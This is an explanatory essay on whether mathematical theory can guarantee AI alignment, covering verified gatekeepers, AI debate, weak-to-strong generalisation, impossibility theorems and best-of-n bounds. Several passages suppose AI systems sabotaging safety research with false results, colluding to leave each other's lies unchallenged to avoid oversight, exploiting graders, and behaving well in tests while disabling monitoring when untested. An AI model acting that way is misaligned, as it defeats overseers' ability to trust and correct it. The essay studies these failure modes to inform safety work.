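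In a reply to Dickson's essay, Omohundro argues that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. An untrusted AI could supply a design with a proof, and a small trusted program could check the proof with little computation. AI is already good at writing proofs, which makes this much more practical than it was in 2024. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but expects it to help much less with modelling the world and specifying harm, at least until it is already superintelligent. Dickson adds that buyers would need to confirm that their machine matches the one in the proof, which could require continual inspections.

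The largest public attempt to build such systems has become narrower in its aims. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, launched its Safeguarded AI programme to show that powerful AI could do economically useful work behind a verified gatekeeper. The agency hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only in this way.

ARIA said in November 2025 that it had cancelled plans to fund a dedicated machine-learning team for the programme. Frontier AI was advancing so quickly, it said, that many of the abilities the team would have developed would probably appear anyway (ARIA, 2025). Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning into tools that help AI agents write models,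 specifications and proofs.

ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. Its eight listed projects share £22 million and work on problems such as containing AI agents and protecting the code in Android phones. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. The programme ends in late 2027.

Secure software would make it harder for a hostile AI to break into other systems, and better containment could help people keep control of an AI they are running. Neither would ensure that an AI used its legitimate powers well. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, safety will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.

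### Combining guarantees

Even if every component has a correct safety proof, the whole system may be unsafe. Suppose a company requires that customer records never leave its network. One AI agent can read the records but can't send email, and another can send email but can't read the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but together they can if the first passes it to the second. Forbidding the agents from sharing customer data would prevent this, but it would also stop them from working together to answer a customer's question. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether their safety case holds when several predictors interact.

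Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in 2026 to work on problems of this kind. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan are cryptographers, and Kalai left OpenAI's safety team to help start the institute. Their model is modern cryptography. They want to define safety properties precisely, invent mechanisms that provide them under stated assumptions, and find out which guarantees still hold when people combine those mechanisms with other models, tools and institutions. They plan to use AI throughout the research.

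RESI is at an early stage and has not yet chosen the topics of its working groups. Possible topics include ways to delegate tasks and verify the results, and incentives for AIs that behave strategically. When asked whether this approach is fast enough, RESI says "it has to be", and argues that definitions and partial results can improve current systems along the way. It also expects that some of its definitions will turn out to be unachievable, and that researchers would then have to reformulate the problem.

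## Can a training method be proved to keep a more capable system honest?

A gatekeeper can block only the harms that someone has specified. Training depends less on a specification, because people can reward good answers without defining what makes them good. But once a model knows more than its graders, a persuasive lie may earn as much reward as the truth. Some theorists are therefore trying to design training methods in which honesty earns the most reward even when the graders are far less capable than the model, and to prove that these methods work.

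### Guarantees in the limit

Most of the proofs they hope for are asymptotic guarantees. When Resolution launched in June 2026, it described such a guarantee as assurance that a training method converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Suppose u(n) is the chance of unsafe behaviour after n rounds of training, and ε is the highest chance that people will accept. The guarantee is that there is some number N for which:

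u(n) ≤ ε whenever n ≥ N

A proof that the risk u(n) falls to zero as the number of rounds n grows is of little practical use unless it also shows how many rounds, N, developers need to reach an acceptable risk. If u(n) = 1/√n, the risk falls to 1% after 10,000 rounds. If u(n) = 1/ln n, that takes about 10⁴³ rounds.

According to Resolution, such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. A classic example is Q-learning, which keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the correct values if the learner keeps trying every action in every situation and shrinks its step sizes at a suitable rate. A language model can't use such a table, because it would need an entry for every possible text. Instead, the model uses the same weights for all texts, so correcting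 one answer can spoil another, and the proof no longer applies.

Resolution plans to prove guarantees from assumptions about the training process, then try to make real training fit those assumptions as closely as possible. It accepts that the assumptions may not strictly hold, so experiments would still be needed even with a formal proof.

### Debate

Debate is the best-studied candidate for such a proof. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AIs on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two AIs compete in a zero-sum game in which each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The judge only has to recognise the flaw in a bad answer after the other AI has pointed it out, not find it.

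Irving and colleagues give the example of two AIs, Alice and Bob, debating where a user should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who decided before Bob's reply would have chosen wrongly. The debate never covers beaches or prices, because each AI picks the one line of argument it expects to win with.

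To study how much this could achieve, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that must run fast, in the sense used earlier for verifying networks. If a single AI gives this judge an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can settle the problems whose solutions are quick to check. If two AIs debate and both play optimally, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomically long time. Theorists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

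Counting prime numbers shows how a limited judge can manage this. Suppose Alice overstates the number of primes below a trillion by one. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. If her two numbers add up to her false total, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob identifies a wrong one. Alice must then split that half the same way. After 40 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Alice's best strategy is to give the true total at the start.

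Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". The proof assumes that both AIs have unlimited computing power and play optimally. Whether debate would work with people depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which only experiments can test.

Training also has to find the optimal strategies, and a game can have an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve alone) that training never reaches. For example, suppose one player chooses a number x, the other chooses y, and the first wins xy points from the second. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players learn by gradient steps of size η, x becomes x + ηy while y becomes y − ηx, so x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. With η = 0.1, the players are about 145 times as far from the equilibrium after 1,000 steps as at the start. Theorists know how to fix this in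 simple games, but nobody has proved that training finds the equilibrium when the players are large networks debating in ordinary language. Resolution lists this as an open problem, since debate is useless if training can't reach its safe equilibria.

### Can the honest side afford to win?

In the 2018 result, the honest AI might need an exponential amount of computation to win. A real system couldn't do that much, so a liar might win because defending the truth took too much computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed versions of debate that avoid this problem. In these versions, the honest AI needs only modestly more computation than it would take to solve the problem being debated, and it can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

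Their simplest theorem covers a task that takes T steps and S units of memory. The honest AI needs computation at most proportional to T log T, which is about 20 times T when T is a million. The judge needs computation proportional to S log T, plus a fixed number of human judgements, however long the task is. For example, an AI could draft a long contract and give its reasons for every clause. A second AI would name the step it disputed, and people would judge only a few sentences. After training, the human judgements stop, and users trust the first AI's answer as long as the second doesn't object.

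Brown-Cohen and colleagues also explain why two AIs have to compete. Computer scientists already knew how a weak checker can verify the work of a single powerful program that it doesn't trust. But those methods require a task with an exact mathematical definition, and their main theorems fail if some steps depend on human judgement that nobody can write out as code. Competition makes efficient checking possible again in those cases. The researchers also prove a version of their result for human judgements that vary at random, and they checked that version's main theorem in Lean.

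*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. For the class of problems it studies, which is slightly broader than PSPACE, this number grows at most logarithmically with the problem's size, so squaring the size only doubles the upper limit.

All this saves human time only if the AIs can write out their reasoning in steps that people could check, given enough time. Irving doubts that intelligence usually works this way. Irving told 80,000 Hours that people often guess an answer and construct the reasons afterwards, and that models do the same. An AI might reach a correct answer through an intuition that it can't break into checkable steps, and then these theorems wouldn't help it convince anyone.

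### Obfuscated arguments

A more specific problem came from experiments with people. Irving hired the researcher Beth Barnes at OpenAI to run debates about physics problems in front of judges who didn't know the answers. The researchers found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to prevent them, until they found one they couldn't prevent. The dishonest debater would present a long, complicated argument that sounded plausible but was wrong somewhere, and neither debater knew where. When the honest debater protested, the other could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw could point to it.

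Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 100 different steps at random has only a 10% chance of finding the flaw. The halving method that caught Alice's false total doesn't work here either, because the honest debater can't tell which half contains the flaw.

If judges rejected every long argument they couldn't check, an honest AI would lose whenever it defended one of the true conclusions that only long arguments support. Irving thinks the problem could affect every method that uses AI to help supervise AI, including those companies use now.

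### Betting on each step

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a response called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the two debate that claim until they reach one a person can judge. The estimator can win without locating the flaw in the prover's argument, as long as the prover can't find a mistake in the estimator's probabilities.

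In the example with 1,000 steps, the estimator could give every step a probability of 99.9%. A simplified version of the prover's challenge is a bet. If the prover says that 99.9% is too low for some step, it wins 0.001 points when the step is right and loses 0.999 when it is wrong. Since the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, its average winnings are:

0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

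Each of the argument's 1,000 steps is estimated to be 99.9% likely to be correct. If the conclusion needs all of them and their errors are independent, the probability that it is true is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge shouldn't accept it.

But the same estimates would undermine a correct argument. An honest prover who knew that all 1,000 steps were right could gain only 0.001 points by saying so. Raising every estimate to 99.99% would make the conclusion 90% likely, but a judge would have to check thousands of similar steps to tell 99.9% from 99.99%.

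The theorem therefore assumes stability, meaning that true answers have at least one argument whose conclusion barely changes when the estimates change slightly. Suppose a claim rests on ten independent experiments, any six of which would establish it. Lowering the probability that each experiment is sound from 95% to 90% still leaves the claim more than 99.8% likely. Given stability, the honest AI can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

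The method makes progress against false claims, but it may reject some true ones, and nobody knows how many important questions have stable answers. In 2026 Irving still said there was no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

### From a theorem to a safety case

Even a perfect debate game would only be one part of an argument that a real system is safe. Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what else a developer would need. Their example is an AI research assistant that could sabotage an AI company's safety work by reporting false results. The case for trusting it rests on four claims:

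1. Training has made the assistant good at the debate game.
2. An AI that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. Continued training keeps it honest while people use it.
4. People use it only where a few errors would do little harm.

The first claim requires training to converge, and the model might prevent that by never trying certain strategies. Training can reinforce only what the model does, so a model that never tried being honest would never learn that honesty earns more reward. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore calls for an "exploration guarantee", a demonstration that the model isn't passing up substantial reward. With this guarantee and a mostly trustworthy reward, developers would not have to search for signs of scheming, which is hard to define.

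Exploration is easy to guarantee for a single choice. If training makes the model try the honest option 1% of the time, the chance that it never does so in 1,000 attempts is about 0.004%. But if honesty were rewarded only after 100 such choices in a row, the chance of trying the whole sequence would be 10⁻²⁰⁰ per attempt. Random exploration can't cover sequences that long, and nobody has proved that an alternative works for large networks.

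The second claim depends on solving the problem of obfuscated arguments and on good human judgements. The third addresses distribution shift. As new kinds of tasks appear, developers keep running debates on them and training on the results. This corrects errors only after they have happened, so the fourth claim is necessary.

The error rate people can tolerate depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose each research project uses 50 of the assistant's results, and sabotaging a project takes at least ten false ones. If each result has an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that a given project is sabotaged is less than one in ten billion. But over 20 projects the assistant produces 1,000 results, and it could lie in 1% of them and put all ten lies in the same project. A proof that the assistant is honest 99% of the time on average would hold in both cases.

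### What happened when people tried debate

In the first debate experiment, in 2018, two programs (the debaters) took turns revealing pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit to a third program (the judge), which had to name the digit. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six pixels chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels.

*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from about 2024, describes later experiments that used language. Judges had to answer questions about a story they hadn't read, while the debaters had read it and could show them verified quotations. For comparison, some judges heard instead from a single "consultant" who was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Julian Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that, with competitive human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after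 a consultation. In later work with language models, judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, as the theory requires.

Debate may help largely because the debaters can see a story that the judge can't. DeepMind researchers found no clear benefit when a weaker model judged debates about science and general knowledge in which the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. These experiments also test whether debate helps a judge choose an answer, not whether training with debate makes a model honest.

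Irving told 80,000 Hours that models can manage only a couple of turns of back-and-forth argument before their accuracy decays, while people can debate for hours. A superintelligent system wouldn't have this limitation, but models still had it in 2026, so experiments with them can't yet test the long debates that the theorems describe.

According to the talk, truthfulness would not solve the whole alignment problem. A judge can check whether an AI followed an instruction, but the instruction may not express what the user meant, and what the user meant may not be what they would want after more thought. Two honest AIs could debate the first question well without settling the other two.

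### Can a student outgrow a weak teacher?

Debate is meant to make the supervisor stronger. Theorists have also studied whether a capable model can learn to do better than a weak supervisor without such help, which is called weak-to-strong generalisation. OpenAI researchers tried this in 2023 by training GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With one of their methods, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

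Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between them

All three quantities are averages of squared differences. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the student disagrees with the teacher by 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

The proof is mostly geometry. It treats a model's answers to all the questions as one point in space, so that the squared distance between two models' points is the average squared difference between their answers. It assumes that the points the student can reach form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the straight line between any two of its points, and that the correct answers are in this set. Training moves the student to the point in the set nearest the teacher. In the triangle formed by the student, the teacher and the correct answers,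 the angle at the student must be at least 90 degrees, because otherwise the student could get closer to the teacher by moving towards the correct answers. Pythagoras's theorem then gives the inequality.

Developers can measure the disagreement without knowing any correct answers, as they would need to when supervising a superhuman system. But they would have to know that the conditions held. Convexity holds if they train only a final linear layer and keep the rest of the network fixed, but it generally fails when they train the whole network. If the correct answers are outside the set, the student may disagree with the teacher and be worse.

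The theorem also gives less assurance as the student becomes more flexible. Suppose the teacher always approves a certain kind of persuasive lie. A limited student might be unable to learn that pattern and end up closer to the truth. A more capable student could copy the teacher's mistakes perfectly, in which case their disagreement is zero and the bound on the student's error stays at 0.20. The student may well know the right answers, but this kind of training doesn't reward it for giving them.

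### Mistakes that end the learning

Guarantees for learning agents also have a problem with irreversible failures. Vanessa Kosoy's research programme treats alignment as a question in learning theory. Its central tool is the regret bound, which limits how much less reward an agent gets than it would have got by following the best strategy from the start.

Suppose an agent has T turns to press one of two buttons. One always gives 1 point and the other gives nothing. The agent can try both, lose at most one point, and press the better button from then on. Its regret averages at most 1/T per turn, which shrinks to zero as T grows. Now suppose that the bad button also switches off all future rewards. An agent that doesn't know which button is which has a 50% chance of losing everything on its first turn. Its expected regret is one half per turn, however long the game lasts, and no learning algorithm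 can do better.

Kosoy calls such mistakes traps. Most regret bounds assume that there are no traps, or that the agent can start again after each attempt. In 2019 Kosoy proved a bound that needs neither assumption, because the agent can sometimes ask an adviser to choose the action. The adviser must avoid traps and must take the best action at least occasionally. The proof covers only agents that consider a finite number of theories, situations and actions.

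These conditions are reasonable for a robot learning from a skilled operator but doubtful for a superintelligent system. People might not recognise a trap in a plan they didn't understand. They might never take the best action in a task beyond their abilities, so the agent couldn't learn it from them.

Kosoy has also worked with Alexander Appel on agents whose theories of the world are incomplete. The guarantees for cautious verifiers in the previous section assumed that the true theory was among those considered. In Kosoy and Appel's approach, called infra-Bayesianism, a theory may describe only part of the world. For example, it may predict the weather on even-numbered days and leave the other days open. The agent then prepares for the worst outcome the theory allows. This is a more realistic starting point when the world is too complicated for the agent to model fully, but nobody has connected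 it to how developers train large networks.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, at the alignment conference ILIAD III, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving spent 90 minutes discussing whether methods like debate could work. They began by taking turns naming beliefs the other might reject, and the listener raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky's first was that aligning a superintelligence is beyond the reach of current human institutions or any that closely resemble them (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Irving signalled strong disagreement.

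Yudkowsky had given reasons for this pessimism in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. One, which concerns debate, is that AIs intelligent enough to reason about one another may cooperate even when their developers want them to compete. Another is the familiar problem that training teaches a system to exploit its graders' errors.

Debate partly answers the first objection because one AI's gain is the other's loss, so no deal between them can raise both rewards, even over many debates. But this assumes that the AIs pursue only reward in the game. If both also aimed to avoid human oversight, each could gain something outside the game by leaving the other's lies unchallenged. A theorem about optimal play can't rule this out, because an AI with another goal wouldn't be playing optimally. Hilton and colleagues' exploration guarantee is meant to deal with such cases, but it is one of the parts that nobody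 can yet provide.

Irving's optimism is limited too. Resolution writes that all its research bets could fail, and Irving thinks that some training methods may have no good equilibrium, in which case more training would only make the result worse. Irving argues that theorists could identify those methods before anyone uses them on a superintelligent system. Obfuscated arguments are a good precedent, since a few human debaters exposed the problem years before any AI could argue well enough to exploit it. Finding a remedy has been much slower. Researchers described the problem in 2020, and prover-estimator debate solves only part of it. Paul Christiano, who helped invent debate, thinks that no single current approach gives people better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.

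## What do impossibility theorems rule out?

Nobody has yet proved that a training method, a gatekeeper or an analysis of a network's weights would keep a superintelligent system under control. Theorists may need more time, but some researchers argue that mathematics already rules out such guarantees.

### No program can check every program

The best-known argument builds on Alan Turing's 1936 theorem that no program can solve the halting problem. The problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

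Suppose a program could determine whether any program would eventually stop on a given input. It could then be used to build a second program, Contrary, which takes a program's code as input and checks whether that program would stop if given its own code. If it would, Contrary runs forever, and if it wouldn't, Contrary stops. So when given its own code, Contrary stops if and only if it runs forever, which is a contradiction.

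Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this result to AI. They imagine that people keep a superintelligent system in isolation and want to know whether it would be safe to let it act. Their checker, Harm(R, D), has to say whether program R would harm people if it received D, a description of the state of the world. The proof that no such checker can exist has four steps:

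1. Suppose Harm gives the right answer for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm causes harm if T stops, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

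For example, T might search the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. HaltHarm is then harmless only if no such number exists, a claim known as Goldbach's conjecture.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have it and others don't. Even with a perfect mathematical definition of honesty, no checker could correctly decide for every program whether it is honest.

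### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't say that any particular program is impossible to check. A program that prints "hello" and stops is easy to prove harmless.

People can solve the halting problem for very large collections of programs. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No program can identify busy beavers of every size, and they noted that about 40 machines with five states remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case by working out which of about 17 trillion possible machines stop, and a computer checked the proof.

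A checker can also refuse to approve difficult cases, as the gatekeepers described earlier do. If it approves a program only when it finds a proof that the program is harmless, the theorem implies only that it will block some harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people must accept at least a small error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful, but all the errors could be refusals to approve harmless programs.

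Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligent system can't be restricted in this way because it has to be able to run any program and respond to the state of the world. They are partly right. HaltHarm is a single program, yet no checker can tell for every input whether it will do harm. Any system that runs arbitrary code for as long as necessary and then acts on the result has the same problem. But designers could let a system run any computation and still restrict its actions to a few that they have proved harmless.

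### Is superintelligent AI uncontrollable?

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the much broader claim that the control problem has no solution and that AI can be made safer but never 100% safe. Part of his argument is about the burden of proof. Computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and Yampolskiy has found no proof or rigorous argument that the control problem is.

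Yampolskiy studies the hardest case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself. Anyone who could control such a system could also control easier ones, but easier ones may still be controllable even if this one is not. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully control a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe, and leaves the cases in between for later work. He starts with the hardest case because he expects advancing technology to eventually force people to face it, but this is a forecast about what people will build, not a theorem.

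Yampolskiy also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. Yudkowsky distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from the weaker complaint "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy aims for a proof, but the undecidability theorems prove only that a perfect checker of arbitrary programs is impossible. The lack of a proof that control is possible is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that control is impossible.

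Yampolskiy adds that anything less than complete safety is insufficient when humanity's survival is at stake. This standard does not distinguish a one-in-three chance of extinction from a one-in-a-billion chance, because both fall short of 100% safety.

### Systems that always stop

Developers can choose which programs to write, so they don't have to check arbitrary ones. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building only AIs that are guaranteed to stop within a limited number of steps.

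Most neural networks perform a fixed-length calculation to produce a single output, so that calculation always halts. If the input has L bits, a computer could in principle try all 2^L inputs and compare each output with a definition of acceptable behaviour. Whether every output is acceptable is therefore decidable, meaning that some program would always get the right answer eventually. But a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 16,000 bits, which gives about 10^4,816 possible inputs, too many for any computer to check. Melo and colleagues instead suggest a gatekeeper that replaces any bad output with a harmless default.

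The guarantee fails when developers run a network in a loop. A language model keeps writing until it produces an end marker, which it might never do, and an agent can call the model again and again. Developers can restore the guarantee with a counter that stops the whole system after a set number of steps.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping doesn't make a system aligned. An agent could do harm in its first second, or start another program elsewhere before its time ran out. Someone also has to define acceptable behaviour, which Melo and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty.

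In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A computer can check whether a statement is true of one fixed finite system, but no program can decide, for every statement, whether it is true of all finite systems. This matters because an AI that can modify itself could become a system that nobody has checked. Gumbau Mezquita then uses Rice's theorem to show that, for certain rules of self-modification, no program can decide in every case whether the next step will change a system from safe to unsafe or the reverse.

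A system could keep changing and still have a lasting certificate of safety if it modified itself only after a trusted program had checked a proof that the new version was safe. It would have to give up any improvement it couldn't prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have such a certificate, but the theorem covers only modification rules that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, so it doesn't apply to this system. Even some of the rules it does cover have results that are easy to predict. For example, if a rule replaces every system with the same unsafe program, the next version will always be unsafe.

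### Two policies that pass the same tests

People who can observe only a system's behaviour face a different limit. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation. Suppose there are eight possible situations, and developers can test only seven of them. Policy A obeys people in all eight. Policy B obeys in the seven tested situations but disobeys in the eighth, where the system has a real chance to disable its monitoring. The two policies give identical results on every test, so no analysis of those results can show which one the developers have.

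*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states a theorem that test data can't show which of two hypotheses about a system is true if both predict that data with the same probabilities. The theorem assumes that evaluators see only behaviour and that the system can respond to signs that it is being tested. Even a request that was tested might therefore count as an untested situation when it comes up in real use.

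Bayes's rule expresses the problem in numbers:

odds of A against B after testing = odds before testing × (chance of the results under A ÷ chance of the results under B)

Both policies were certain to produce these results, so the ratio in brackets is 1 and the odds don't change. Testing is still useful because it eliminates every policy that fails. But with 30 untested situations and two possible actions in each, about a billion policies remain. If all of them were equally likely, the chance of obedience in any one untested situation would be one half, however many tests the system had passed.

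Real networks do far better than that on new inputs, so training must favour some of the remaining policies over others. Any conclusion about untested situations therefore depends on an assumption about which policies training tends to produce, and a theory of deep learning could supply evidence for that assumption. In the bracket experiment described earlier, for example, researchers changed how often networks learned each of two rules that fitted the training data equally well. Suppose a theory, perhaps singular learning theory, showed that a training method produces policy A 9,999 times as often as policy B. The odds in favour of A would then be 9,999 to one, both before and after a perfect set of test results.

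Developers can also look inside the network, since policies A and B must have different weights. But cryptographers have proved that if certain mathematical problems are hard, a network's maker can build in behaviour that no practical inspection would find.

### Agreeing on many values

Even a perfect checker would need people to decide what counts as good behaviour. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication this takes. In the model, N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree about M objectives, such as honesty and privacy. They start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, any two of them give each objective scores within ε of each other. In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange is at least proportional to:

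M × N² × log(1/ε)

The total would grow this way if every pair of agents had to exchange a number, accurate to within ε, for every objective. The limit doesn't depend on computing power, so superintelligence wouldn't remove it.

Suppose one person and one AI have to agree to within 1%, and the constant of proportionality is 1 (using logarithms to base 2). Agreeing on ten objectives then takes about 270 bits. A person answering one yes-or-no question every ten seconds would need about 45 minutes to supply them all. A million objectives would take more than eight years without a break.

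Nayebi concludes that trying to encode all human values is intractable and recommends agreeing on a small set. That is sensible advice, but the work required grows in proportion to the number of objectives, so it is impractical only if there are enormously many, for example if every possible situation needed its own. The formula also describes the hardest combination of objectives and starting beliefs, whereas many real values overlap. And language models learn a lot about human values from existing text, which takes none of a supervisor's time.

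Nayebi proves another limit for agents that learn about one another's beliefs by random sampling. If two agents disagree only about a dangerous situation that occurs with probability ν, they may need about 1/ν samples to discover the disagreement. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, or earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough set of situations. This is much like the difficulty of finding rare failures through testing. Nayebi advises concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety.

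The paper's most dramatic calculation is less informative because it gives an upper limit for one particular procedure. For two agents with limited computing power and a single task, that limit is far more steps than there are atoms in the universe, but a better procedure might be much faster.

### When an assumption turns out to be false

Turing's theorem doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, but many other impossibility results do. These results show that one problem is hard if another is, so they stop being informative if someone finds a fast method for the second.

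The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is a common assumption of this kind. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the logic problem described earlier, takes at least 2^(cn) time when there are n variables.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that the hypothesis is false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is 2 raised to a power proportional to:

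n × (log log n) / √(log n)

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero, so for large enough n the algorithm is faster than 2^(cn) for any fixed c. But it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.13 for 2^10,000 variables. Simpler proofs soon followed, including one described in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard. For example, they proved that if the hypothesis is true, finding a large group of points in a network that are all connected to one another takes exponential time. The proof is still correct, but it is no longer evidence of how long the problem takes.

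None of the impossibility theorems in this section relies on the hypothesis. Alfonseca and colleagues' result rests on the halting problem, Nayebi's formula counts bits of communication, and the argument about policies A and B requires only that they behave alike in tests. Verifying ReLU networks also remains NP-complete, because that classification doesn't depend on any particular running time.

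Gumbau Mezquita's claim that checking even a single fixed system can take exponential time needs correcting. It assumes only that some problems in PSPACE have no fast solution, in the sense of "fast" used earlier for verifying networks. Slower methods may still take less than exponential time, as the new algorithm for 3-SAT does.

### How to read an impossibility theorem

A theorem about all systems may imply little about any one of them. "No checker works for every system" is a weaker claim than "there is a system for which no checker works", because the first can be true even if every system has a checker that works for it.

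It also matters whether the theorem rules out approximate answers or only exact ones. Undecidability theorems rule out a checker that is always right, but not one that is usually right or one that sometimes rejects safe systems but never approves unsafe ones. The argument about policies A and B rules out more, because without some assumption about training, passing the tests doesn't even make obedience in the untested situation probable.

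Finally, a task can be infeasible in the worst case but manageable in typical ones. Gumbau Mezquita points out that no computer could search all of the roughly 10⁴⁴ positions in chess. Chess programs still beat the best human players because they only need good moves in the positions that come up.

Worst-case theorems matter more when someone is looking for the worst case. Developers can choose a design that is easy to check, but a superintelligent system designing its own successor might choose one that no available checker could verify. People would then have to refuse to run the successor unless it came with a proof.

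## What can theory realistically offer alignment work?

Impossibility theorems don't rule out modest guarantees, and one already applies to large language models. Developers can have a model write several answers to the same request, score each one with a second model (a reward model), and show the user only the answer with the highest score. This method, best-of-n sampling, usually improves the average answer. It might also select a harmful answer that the reward model scores highly, but a short proof gives an upper bound on how often this can happen.

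### A guarantee for best-of-n sampling

Let p be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. The system can show the user a harmful answer only if at least one of the n answers is harmful, and the chance of that is no greater than the sum of their separate chances:

chance of showing a harmful answer ≤ n × p

If p is one in a million and the system picks from 1,000 answers, the chance is at most one in a thousand. The proof makes no assumption about the reward model, so the limit holds even if an enemy designed the scores to favour harm. It also holds for networks of any size.

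A related method ranks the model's possible answers by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so no answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Jessica Taylor named this quantilisation in 2016. *When to use quantilization* explains that Taylor proved no other method with the same 1/q limit achieves a higher average score.

To use either guarantee, developers need a good estimate of p under deployment conditions. The guarantee also weakens as the method gets more powerful. If a model solves a hard problem once in a billion attempts, developers need about a billion samples for a good chance of solving it. If p is one in a million, n × p is then 1,000 and the bound is vacuous. Best-of-n can only safely bring out abilities that the original model shows much more often than it does harm. But the ideas that would make a system superintelligent are probably extremely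 rare in the output of today's models.

### Why the usual penalty is weaker

Developers also train models directly to earn high scores, often subtracting a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become, averaged over the new model's answers.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that best-of-n sampling never moves further from the original model than:

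ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this is about 5.9 nats. But a model can stay within 5.9 nats and be far more dangerous. If it gives the one-in-a-million harmful answer with probability a, and otherwise behaves as before, the divergence is about:

a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln(1 − a)

This reaches 5.9 when a is about 48%. So the same KL divergence allows harm in nearly half of all answers, whereas best-of-n sampling limits it to one in a thousand. This is because best-of-n limits how much more likely each answer can become, while KL divergence limits only an average.

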